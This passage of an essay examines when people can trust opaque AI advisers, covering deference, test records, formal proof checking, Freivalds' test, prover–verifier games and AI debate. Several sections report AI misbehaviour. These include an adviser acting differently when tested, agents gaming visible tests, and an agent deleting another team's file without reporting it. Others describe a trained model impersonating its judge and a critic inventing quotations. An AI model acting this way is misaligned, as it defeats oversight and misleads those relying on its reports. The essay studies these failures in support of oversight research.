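Lange rejects preemptionism because of three objections philosophers have raised to deferring completely to human authorities. He thinks all three are stronger when the authority is an AI system.

One objection is that authorities make mistakes and can overlook things a non-expert knows. People usually remember this about human experts. But when a system has an excellent record and nobody can see its reasoning, users may assume it has already accounted for what they know. A doctor, for instance, might assume the system had accounted for a patient's allergy.

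Another objection is that deference can trap people in communities that have taught them to trust bad authorities, because deferring means setting aside the reasons that might have made them doubt. AI systems could make this worse by influencing what people read and believe. Lange adds that they don't show the hesitation or accessible reasoning that helps people recognise an unreliable expert. Some systems do give signs of uncertainty, however. KataGo's network gives each possible move a weight, for example, and many medical systems report a probability with each diagnosis. Such numbers help only if someone has checked them against results.

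The last objection is that people who replace their own reasons with an authority's answer may end up with no reasons. They can often partly reconstruct a human expert's reasoning, but an opaque system gives them only an answer. A doctor who defers to the system's diagnosis becomes dependent on it and understands the patient's illness no better. Someone who cares only about getting the right diagnosis might accept this until the system fails and the doctor has no reasoning of their own to use instead.

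Lange's alternative is to treat the system's answer as one weighty reason among the user's other reasons. Once a system has shown that it is better than the user in some field, the user should normally defer to it, but should withhold or reconsider that deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
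- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In practice this is closer to preemptionism than it sounds. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, however strongly they disagree. The main difference is that the user has to keep thinking about the case to notice when a condition does hold. The conditions deal with new kinds of case and with private information, but they provide little protection against shared errors. If the adviser, the user and every other authority make the same mistake, no disagreement arises to give anyone a reason to look again.

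The fourth condition can often be applied to an opaque system, because a list of the information the system received is often enough, even if the user can't see what it considered. Without knowing how the system weighs symptoms, the doctor can find out that it never received the patient's allergies. Krishnan makes a similar suggestion about how people could combine their own judgement with a system's.

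Lange also hopes that his account will stop experts from losing their skills, because it requires them to stay alert. But a good record may make staying alert harder. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua that Buijsman describes, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate, and they put in less time and effort. A hospital that adopts a system because of its test results could therefore find that its doctors get worse results with it than expected. It would need a record of how the doctors and the system perform together, which London's proposed trials could provide.

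Lange thinks few current AI systems deserve this kind of deference. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions holds. Systems that read one kind of medical image come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical testing and doctors have a way to question strange results.

### How much a clean record proves

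A short record is weak evidence of accuracy. If Shah's doctor knew only that the model had been right in nine of the ten cases it had handled, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be as low as 61 per cent.

Suppose instead that an adviser makes no serious errors in 300 test cases. If its true rate of serious errors were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, after *n* cases without a serious error, they can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. If they see one serious error, they need about 470 cases in total to reach the same conclusion as they did with 300.

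A serious error rate just under 1 per cent could still mean almost 10,000 such errors a year if the system advised a million patients annually. To show that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 uses, testers would need about 300,000 cases without one. Durán mentions that Paul Humphreys uses the term statistically insignificant but serious errors for failures that barely affect a system's score but do great harm.

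Engineers can sometimes limit the harm from a system's failures without knowing how often it fails. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave some patients radiation overdoses because of software faults. Durán blames poor testing, unclear error messages, and the lack of any backup to prevent a software fault from causing a catastrophe. Such a backup can cap a radiation dose, but it is harder to see what would limit the harm from bad advice about a war or an economy.

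The calculation also assumes that the test cases are like those the system will handle in use, and that the system stays the same. When a company updates its model, the old version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

The assumption would fail in a more worrying way if a system could tell tests from real use and behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. More tests of the same kind would have lengthened the cars' record without giving better evidence of how much they polluted on the road. An AI adviser might do something similar without being designed to, if its training rewarded good behaviour in situations it could recognise as tests. Testers would then have to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or check what the system does after release.

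A system can also have a clean record because it isn't yet able to do much harm. Suppose a company's models have never caused a disaster, mainly because they lack the skills to cause one rather than because the company's safeguards or training methods work well. Their record would be weak evidence about the more capable models the company builds next.

### Good results and fair procedures

Even a perfect test might not be enough. Buijsman interprets London, Krishnan and Durán as assuming that a procedure is justified if it leads to the right results often enough. The philosopher John Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. The usual example is a criminal trial, which nobody expects to always convict the guilty and release the innocent. On this view, defence lawyers and impartial judges are valuable because they make correct verdicts more likely.

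Critics such as Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie reply that defendants should have a chance to speak and present evidence even when this isn't necessary for reaching the right verdict. If a court replaced trials with a program that could predict the verdicts of careful trials from police files with 99 per cent accuracy, it would rarely reach a different verdict, but it would send people to prison without having listened to them. A better record wouldn't answer this objection, because defendants would still have no chance to speak.

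Some defenders of the view accept this outside medicine. Shah thinks the law should require explanations when AI systems automatically refuse people bail, loans, housing or job interviews. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, makes a similar distinction within medicine. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

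Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. The system's record supports its prediction but can't show which risk is worth taking, so Durán and Jongsma want doctors to discuss the options with patients or their families. If a system recommended antibiotics instead of giving a prediction, it would be making that choice for them, and its record of predicting sepsis wouldn't show that it had chosen well.

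There is also a political objection that a state must not let powerful institutions use systems whose decisions nobody can justify to the public. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* replies that the state may owe citizens only its reasons for permitting a system, not an account of how the system works. A regulator that has tested a medical system for accuracy and safety can give such reasons, as it does for drugs. The paper makes this argument at least for lower-risk medical systems. The argument is less convincing for a parole board, because prisoners want to know why the board refused them in particular.

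Patients may care more about results than about explanations. Durán and Jongsma question whether transparency matters as much for public acceptance as other writers have suggested. They cite a few qualitative studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included its reliability, better diagnosis, proper training for doctors and a doctor's continued involvement. Such studies can show what patients think about, but not how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. People asking for a loan or for parole might also answer differently from patients, who can usually assume that their doctor shares their goals.

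## The view that people should check the answer and not the reasoning

People can test some answers directly, without relying on the adviser's reasons or track record. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 will probably take someone several minutes of trying divisors, but confirming the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, an opaque program or a lucky guess.

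*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that many methods of scalable oversight assume that recognising a good answer is generally easier than producing one. This assumption holds for only some questions. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can check that move 37 was legal, but to check that it was the best move, they would have to compare it with the alternatives, which is about as hard as choosing the move.

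### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the strongest checks. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a conventional paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can run the program, and the check requires no mathematical insight.

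The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs in November that VP ≠ VNP, again with versions in Lean. VP ≠ VNP means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for a grid of numbers, when the grid is large.

Nobody has to trust the author of such a proof. The Navier–Stokes result is an unusually clear example because its origins are in dispute. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes the complaint of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related problems for almost a year with OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster asked whether the company's model had trained on those sessions and says he received no answer. OpenAI denies all the allegations (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough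 amid swirl of controversy*). A reader could believe Buckmaster's whole account and still accept the theorem. Some mathematicians complain that results obtained this way add little to human understanding, but that is no reason to doubt that the results are true.

Until recently, this kind of checking took too much work for most purposes. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that a person needed about 40 hours to translate one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form that a computer could check. Cook guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which would make 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The comparison is rough, since 17 hours is elapsed time and doesn't show how much computing OpenAI used, but the effort required has clearly fallen a great deal. Cook now uses AI to write formal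 proofs just to check a blog post, and suggests that businesses could use them to check practical claims, such as whether a set of security policies is consistent or whether an automated contract could ever cost them more than a certain amount.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and asks for a proof that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so the company could receive a correct proof about a useless program. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Lean cannot detect this mistake because it has no information about what the company wanted.

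Famous theorems require the same care. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a theorem about a fluid without such a force would be a different theorem. A careful reader would also look up the definitions in the formal statement and check that the proof rests on no extra assumptions. This takes expertise, but much less than following 166 pages of argument.

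### A test that uses coin tosses

People can seldom prove that a piece of advice is right. Tests that take less work but catch a wrong answer only some of the time can still be very useful if people know how often they catch one. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a classic test of this kind in 1977. It checks the product of two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. To calculate each entry in the product, one multiplies the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second and adds up the results. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices this way takes a billion multiplications.

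A small example shows how the test avoids most of this work. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). An adviser says that their product is C, with the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). The last number should be 12, but the person checking doesn't know that. They toss a coin for each column, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose that both coins land heads, which gives the list (1, 1). They then do three short calculations:

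1. Multiply B by the list: (2 × 1 + 0 × 1, 1 × 1 + 3 × 1) = (2, 4).
2. Multiply A by that result: (1 × 2 + 2 × 4, 3 × 2 + 4 × 4) = (10, 22).
3. Multiply C by the original list: (4 × 1 + 6 × 1, 10 × 1 + 13 × 1) = (10, 23).

If C were the product of A and B, steps 2 and 3 would give the same result. The results differ, so C is wrong, and the person has learned this without calculating the correct product.

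If the coins had given (1, 0), both calculations would have produced (4, 10) and the wrong answer would have passed. The check misses the error for two of the four possible lists, (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the wrong answer passes half the time.

A wrong product has at most a one-in-two chance of passing the check, however large the matrices are. Suppose one entry is wrong by *d*, and every coin has landed except the one for that entry's column. In that entry's row, the two results will differ by some number *x* if the last coin lands tails, and by *x* + *d* if it lands heads. Since *d* isn't zero, *x* and *x* + *d* can't both be zero, so at least one side of the coin reveals the error.

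A wrong product therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round and at most a 1/1,024 chance of passing ten. For the larger matrices, ten rounds take about 30 million multiplications instead of a billion.

The adviser must commit to its answer before anyone tosses the coins. If it knew that they would land (1, 0), it could put all its mistakes in the second column. If it commits first, the guarantee holds even if the adviser is far cleverer than the person checking and is trying to deceive them.

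### When the person checking makes mistakes

Unlike a computer, a person doing Freivalds' arithmetic will sometimes slip. Suppose someone carries out each round correctly 98 per cent of the time, and every slip makes a right answer look wrong. A right product then has a 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 per cent, chance of passing all ten rounds, so the person rejects almost one right answer in five. Slips can also let a wrong product through, but this matters much less. The chance of a wrong product passing one round rises from 50 to at most 51 per cent, and of passing all ten from about 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

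Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, base a general theory on this trade-off. In their model, a language model (the prover) defends a fixed claim, and a person (the verifier) has time and energy for only a limited number of checks. In each round, the person picks a check, the model supplies the details needed for it, and the person carries out the check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim.

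Their guarantees depend on two error bounds. One is *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly. The other concerns the person's own slips, and uses *c*, the lowest chance that they perform the check correctly. Together these mean that a false claim passes a round with a probability of at most

*p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

For the person using Freivalds' test, *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.98, so *p* is 0.51. The person starts with a score of 1, divides it by *p* after each check the claim passes, and accepts the claim once the score reaches a target. To accept a false claim no more than 5 per cent of the time, they set the target at 1/0.05, or 20. The score is about 15 after four passes and about 29 after five, so the claim must pass five checks.

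The first theorem is that, under this rule, the person accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 5 per cent, whatever the language model outputs and however it adapts to their questions. When the claim is false, the score either rises by a factor of 1/*p*, with a probability of at most *p*, or falls to zero. Its average therefore never exceeds its starting value of 1, so the score can reach 20 at most one time in 20.

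The second theorem gives a minimum chance of accepting a true claim. This is the product of the probabilities that, in each round, the model gives an adequate answer and the person checks it correctly. If the model always answers adequately and the person checks correctly 98 per cent of the time, the minimum after five rounds is about 90 per cent. A sixth round would lower the risk of accepting a false claim to below 2 per cent, but could reduce the chance of accepting a true claim to 89 per cent. Someone who wants to accept at least 90 per cent of true claims should therefore stop at five rounds.

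Zhang and colleagues use the theory to show that several small checks can succeed where one large check fails. In their example, a person checks the product of two 20-by-20 matrices and wants to accept at most 5 per cent of wrong products and at least 90 per cent of right ones. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact method, but the person carries it out correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time and so might accept 6.2 per cent of wrong products. Five small checks, each a round of Freivalds' test, meet both targets, because the person might then accept only 3.3 per cent of wrong products and would accept at least 91 per cent of right ones.

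This advantage depends on guesses about how tiring each task is. The five small checks need 11,700 arithmetic operations, a quarter fewer than the 15,600 in the full multiplication, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the small checks put 70 per cent less load on the person's mind. When they halve the assumed load of the full multiplication, it also meets both targets and has a better guarantee of accepting correct products. The example proves only that splitting up a check can sometimes help.

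Freivalds' test is also unusually good at finding errors, since a single wrong number shows up in at least half of all possible tests. Mistakes in other kinds of work are easier to miss. Zhang and colleagues imagine a conference organiser checking a schedule for ten sessions. If a speaker called Lee has a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, noticing that overlap is enough to reject the schedule. Accepting a schedule is harder, because if only one of the 100 requirements fails, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. An organiser who gets 90 per cent of checks right would need 332 passes in a row to reach the 5 per cent target, and would almost certainly reject a perfect schedule by mistake along the way. It would be better to go through all 100 requirements once. A contract with one bad clause or a bridge design with one weak joint is more like the schedule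 than the matrices.

Nobody knows yet how reliably people can check a language model's claims in this way. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed a lot about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model defended its answers to exam questions while another questioned it and decided whether to accept them. No people took part. On a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers without any change, and only 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the right answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that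 an answer was right. A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions, with 73 per cent of the right answers accepted and 37 per cent of the wrong ones.

These results don't test the theorems, because the questioning model could ask anything and had no prescribed checks with known error rates. They suggest that free questioning can stop working when the questions are too hard for the judge. The judge may then challenge only the parts it half understands.

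### Training models to give answers that people can check

A model trained only to get answers right may become harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct final answers. Its accuracy improved, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Reviewers who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training continued.

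The researchers then tried a prover–verifier game, which Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A small model, the verifier, learns to score solutions to problems whose answers the researchers already know. A much larger model, the prover, earns rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly. These solutions must be correct when the prover is in its "helpful" role and wrong when it is in its "sneaky" role. A new verifier then trains on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, so that it learns to catch errors the previous one missed, and the prover starts again.

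Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and human reviewers judged them faster and more reliably. This is encouraging because the prover had learned to satisfy a small model rather than people. The prover also learned to deceive with fewer and subtler flaws in its sneaky solutions. Reviewers became worse at spotting these flaws, although this finding comes from a pilot study with some design problems. A company that used this method would have to make sure that its customers received only solutions written in the helpful role.

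The gap in ability between prover and verifier matters too. The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the two were the same size, the verifier didn't become any harder to fool. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak, unclear solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check some work, though they may also have chosen poor settings for those runs. If they are right, the method could fail for an adviser that is far enough ahead of the people it advises.

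The model trained to give checkable answers was also less accurate, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that this model, the helpful prover, got about 60 per cent of the problems right, while the model trained only for correctness got about 80 per cent. A loss in accuracy of this size would be a serious objection to the method for anyone who cares mainly about results.

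Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models, a solver and a translator. They train the solver only for correct answers. The translator then rewrites the solver's work in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator writes arguments for wrong answers so that the verifier learns to reject them. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right alone and 56.9 per cent with the translator. A single model trained in the ordinary game got only 22.3 per cent.

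A translator might learn to produce appealing rationalisations, as might the second model that Muralidharan and colleagues proposed for justifying medical advice. Kim and Lee's training offers some protection because it penalises the translator for making an unusually convincing case for the solver's wrong answer. But like the original game, it works only with problems whose answers the trainers already know.

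The experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but there is less evidence that it makes answers easier to check. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test the results on people, though they say the translated solutions generally became shorter and better organised. They also suggest that the ordinary game did badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. If so, letting the prover reason first might recover some of the lost accuracy without a translator. They call the translator "faithful" when its answer matches the solver's, but the translation need not report how the solver reached that answer.

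### Passing the check without doing the work

Freivalds' test is hard to cheat because the adviser cannot predict the coin tosses and every wrong answer has a chance of being caught. Many everyday checks lack both features. If a programmer accepts any code that passes ten tests the AI agent can see, the agent can write a program that recognises those ten inputs and prints the expected results. This is called reward hacking.

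Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six advanced models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Catching the cheat gave only limited protection, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat. A weak check can therefore get weaker with use, because agents that share their work learn how others got round it.

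Some models cheat far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to track the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it, and someone who checked only the amount of free space would not have noticed.

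GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate is good for its users, but it doesn't make the checks stronger. Someone who accepts its work after a weak check is relying mostly on its record of not cheating, and checking the answer was supposed to make such trust unnecessary. The rates also include only the cheating that Gray Swan recognised.

Better checks can reduce the problem. A programmer can keep the tests secret or generate new ones after the agent has finished, much as the coin tosses come after the adviser's answer. Such tests are good at catching a program that has memorised ten results, but random tests will almost never catch one that fails on a single input in a million. To rule out that kind of failure, the programmer would need a proof, and would have to think carefully about what it should prove.

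### Advice with nothing to check

The theory of Zhang and colleagues covers only claims that are definitely true or false and that a person has a practical way to test. They exclude contested judgements and questions for which the evidence is unavailable, so the theory leaves out much of the advice that people most want from a very capable system.

Checking the answer works for only some medical advice. A biopsy can confirm that a patient has cancer, whatever made the system suspect it, but no test can confirm in advance that this patient will do better with surgery than with radiotherapy. On moral and long-range questions, people can check only parts of the advice. A hospital can confirm that its organ waiting list follows the recommended rule, and a government can check every sum in a fifty-year plan, but these checks don't show whether the rule is fair or the strategy is wise.

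Checking the parts of such advice is still worthwhile, because a plan with false figures is probably bad. But people may treat many passed checks as evidence for the one judgement that nobody has checked. Even when no test of that judgement exists, people might still recognise a flaw in it if somebody pointed it out, which is the hope behind debate between opposing advisers.

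## The view that opposing advisers should argue before a judge

Someone who can't tell whether move 37 was good can still see who wins a game of Go. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from this observation. Suppose a program recommends a move that no human can assess. A second copy of the program can play its best reply, and the two copies can alternate until the game ends. A novice can then count the score. If the players are strong and evenly matched, the result is evidence about the recommended move, even if the novice understood none of the play that followed.

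Irving and colleagues propose doing the same with arguments. Two AI advisers each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest. If so, the judge can be much weaker than the advisers. Because only one adviser can win, each also has a reason to use its persuasive skill to expose the other's mistakes, which helps the judge.

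### How a short debate can settle a long question

In one of their examples, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One adviser, Alice, recommends Alaska. The other, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply to that, Bob wins. The debate continues until one adviser gives up on changing the judge's mind, because the judge may feel sure much earlier and be wrong.

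In a consultancy, only one adviser argues before the judge, who may ask questions. If Alice were the only adviser, she would tell the judge that the passport would be late, and the judge would book a trip to Alaska unless they happened to ask about express passports. Someone who asks a single chatbot for advice is in much the same position.

Debates can be short because the advisers argue only about the point on which they disagree. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that one. After six splits she is left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13. Apart from that check, the judge only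 has to add pairs of numbers. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough. If Alice had given the correct total at the start, none of Bob's challenges would have worked.

The general argument treats the judge as a fast computer program *H* that returns 1 if it sides with Alice on a question *q*. When Alice argues alone, she can win if some statement *x* convinces the judge:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1

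When Bob can reply, she needs a statement that still convinces the judge after every possible reply *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

A judge who hears one adviser can settle problems whose answers are quick to check. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every", which lets the same judge settle harder problems. With enough exchanges and perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since people aren't reliable programs and no AI system debates perfectly.

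The advisers also have to be about equally capable. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute, so usually the same model plays both sides. Unlike lawyers, the advisers can choose which answer to argue for, and both can choose the same one.

Irving and colleagues mainly intend debate as a way to train models. A developer would reward a model for winning debates, hoping this would make it honest, and users could then accept its answers without watching it argue. Researchers have therefore tested both whether debates make judges more accurate and whether training on debates makes models better.

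### When the debaters know something the judge does not

Irving and colleagues ran a first experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. The dishonest debater couldn't misreport a pixel but could pick misleading ones. It succeeded mostly by arguing that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the time.

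Later experiments used questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer such questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by letting the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

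In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used stronger language models as debaters and found that making them more persuasive made judges more accurate. This supports the idea that persuasive skill can help a judge, but the debaters also had a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helps less when judges can read the text themselves, which suggests that its advantage came partly from the debaters finding the relevant passages.

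Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in 2024 on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These tasks are a better model of opaque advice than tasks where the debaters have only read more than the judge, because an adviser can show the judge what it has read but has no such passage to show when its advantage is better reasoning.

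### A test with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on non-experts, without giving the debaters a hidden text. They analysed 507 people's judgements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements and rated their confidence. Most then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement, and chose again. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up.

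One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The first debater argued that the United States had banned them, pointing out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the ban kept it off profitable routes across America. The second argued that the government had only funded research and had given up when supersonic passenger travel proved unviable, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who has heard of Concorde can see that the first debater is right, but others must work out which debater is inventing facts.

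In the main debate condition, 92 people judged alone, and the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. About 21 per cent switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4 per cent switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, 80 people questioned a single adviser, and the share who were right fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

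This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it beats consultancy. The people who read debates started with less accurate beliefs, so they had more room to improve. Their final score was nine percentage points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could easily produce between groups this small. They were still wrong 42 per cent of the time about facts that anyone could look up.

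Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judgements. After the experiment, they sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and gave more weight to the votes of people who were more confident. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after them. Ordinary majority voting reached 62.5 per cent. In a separate condition, people talked in small groups after reading a debate, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

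AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they could learn little from a debate and might be persuaded to abandon a right answer. The results matter for training because developers would need AI judges for most debates, as people are too slow and expensive to judge them all.

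### Debate as a source of training rewards

A developer who trains a model on tasks without known answers needs a way to decide which attempts to reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate makes those decisions more accurate. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution. The models defended only positions they had chosen. In many earlier experiments, researchers had assigned the consultant a false answer about half the time, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is.

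The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, where debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. One judge checked the solution for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. With only five pairings, this pattern is plausible but not established.

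Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on long exchanges to let a weak judge settle hard problems. These problems may have been easy enough for one good objection to settle.

Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the rewards, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

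Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it in that role for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it using the true answers. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

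Training did not make the critic honest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, and it began to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Irving and colleagues had hoped that training would lead both sides to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. But their version lets both advisers support the same answer, while this critic could earn a reward only by opposing the solution. A dishonest critic can still help train an accurate proposer, but it would be a mistake to trust the critic's claims without checking them.

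All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to score the judges. Nobody has shown that debate would help a hospital choose a fair rule for allocating organs. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when the question is subjective. Such questions may also require a judge to weigh many considerations together, while a debate follows one line of argument to its end.

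### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of Alice's total was wrong. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described arguments in which neither side can find the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls these obfuscated arguments a major obstacle for the theory of debate, because a dishonest debater can efficiently produce one that its opponent cannot efficiently refute.

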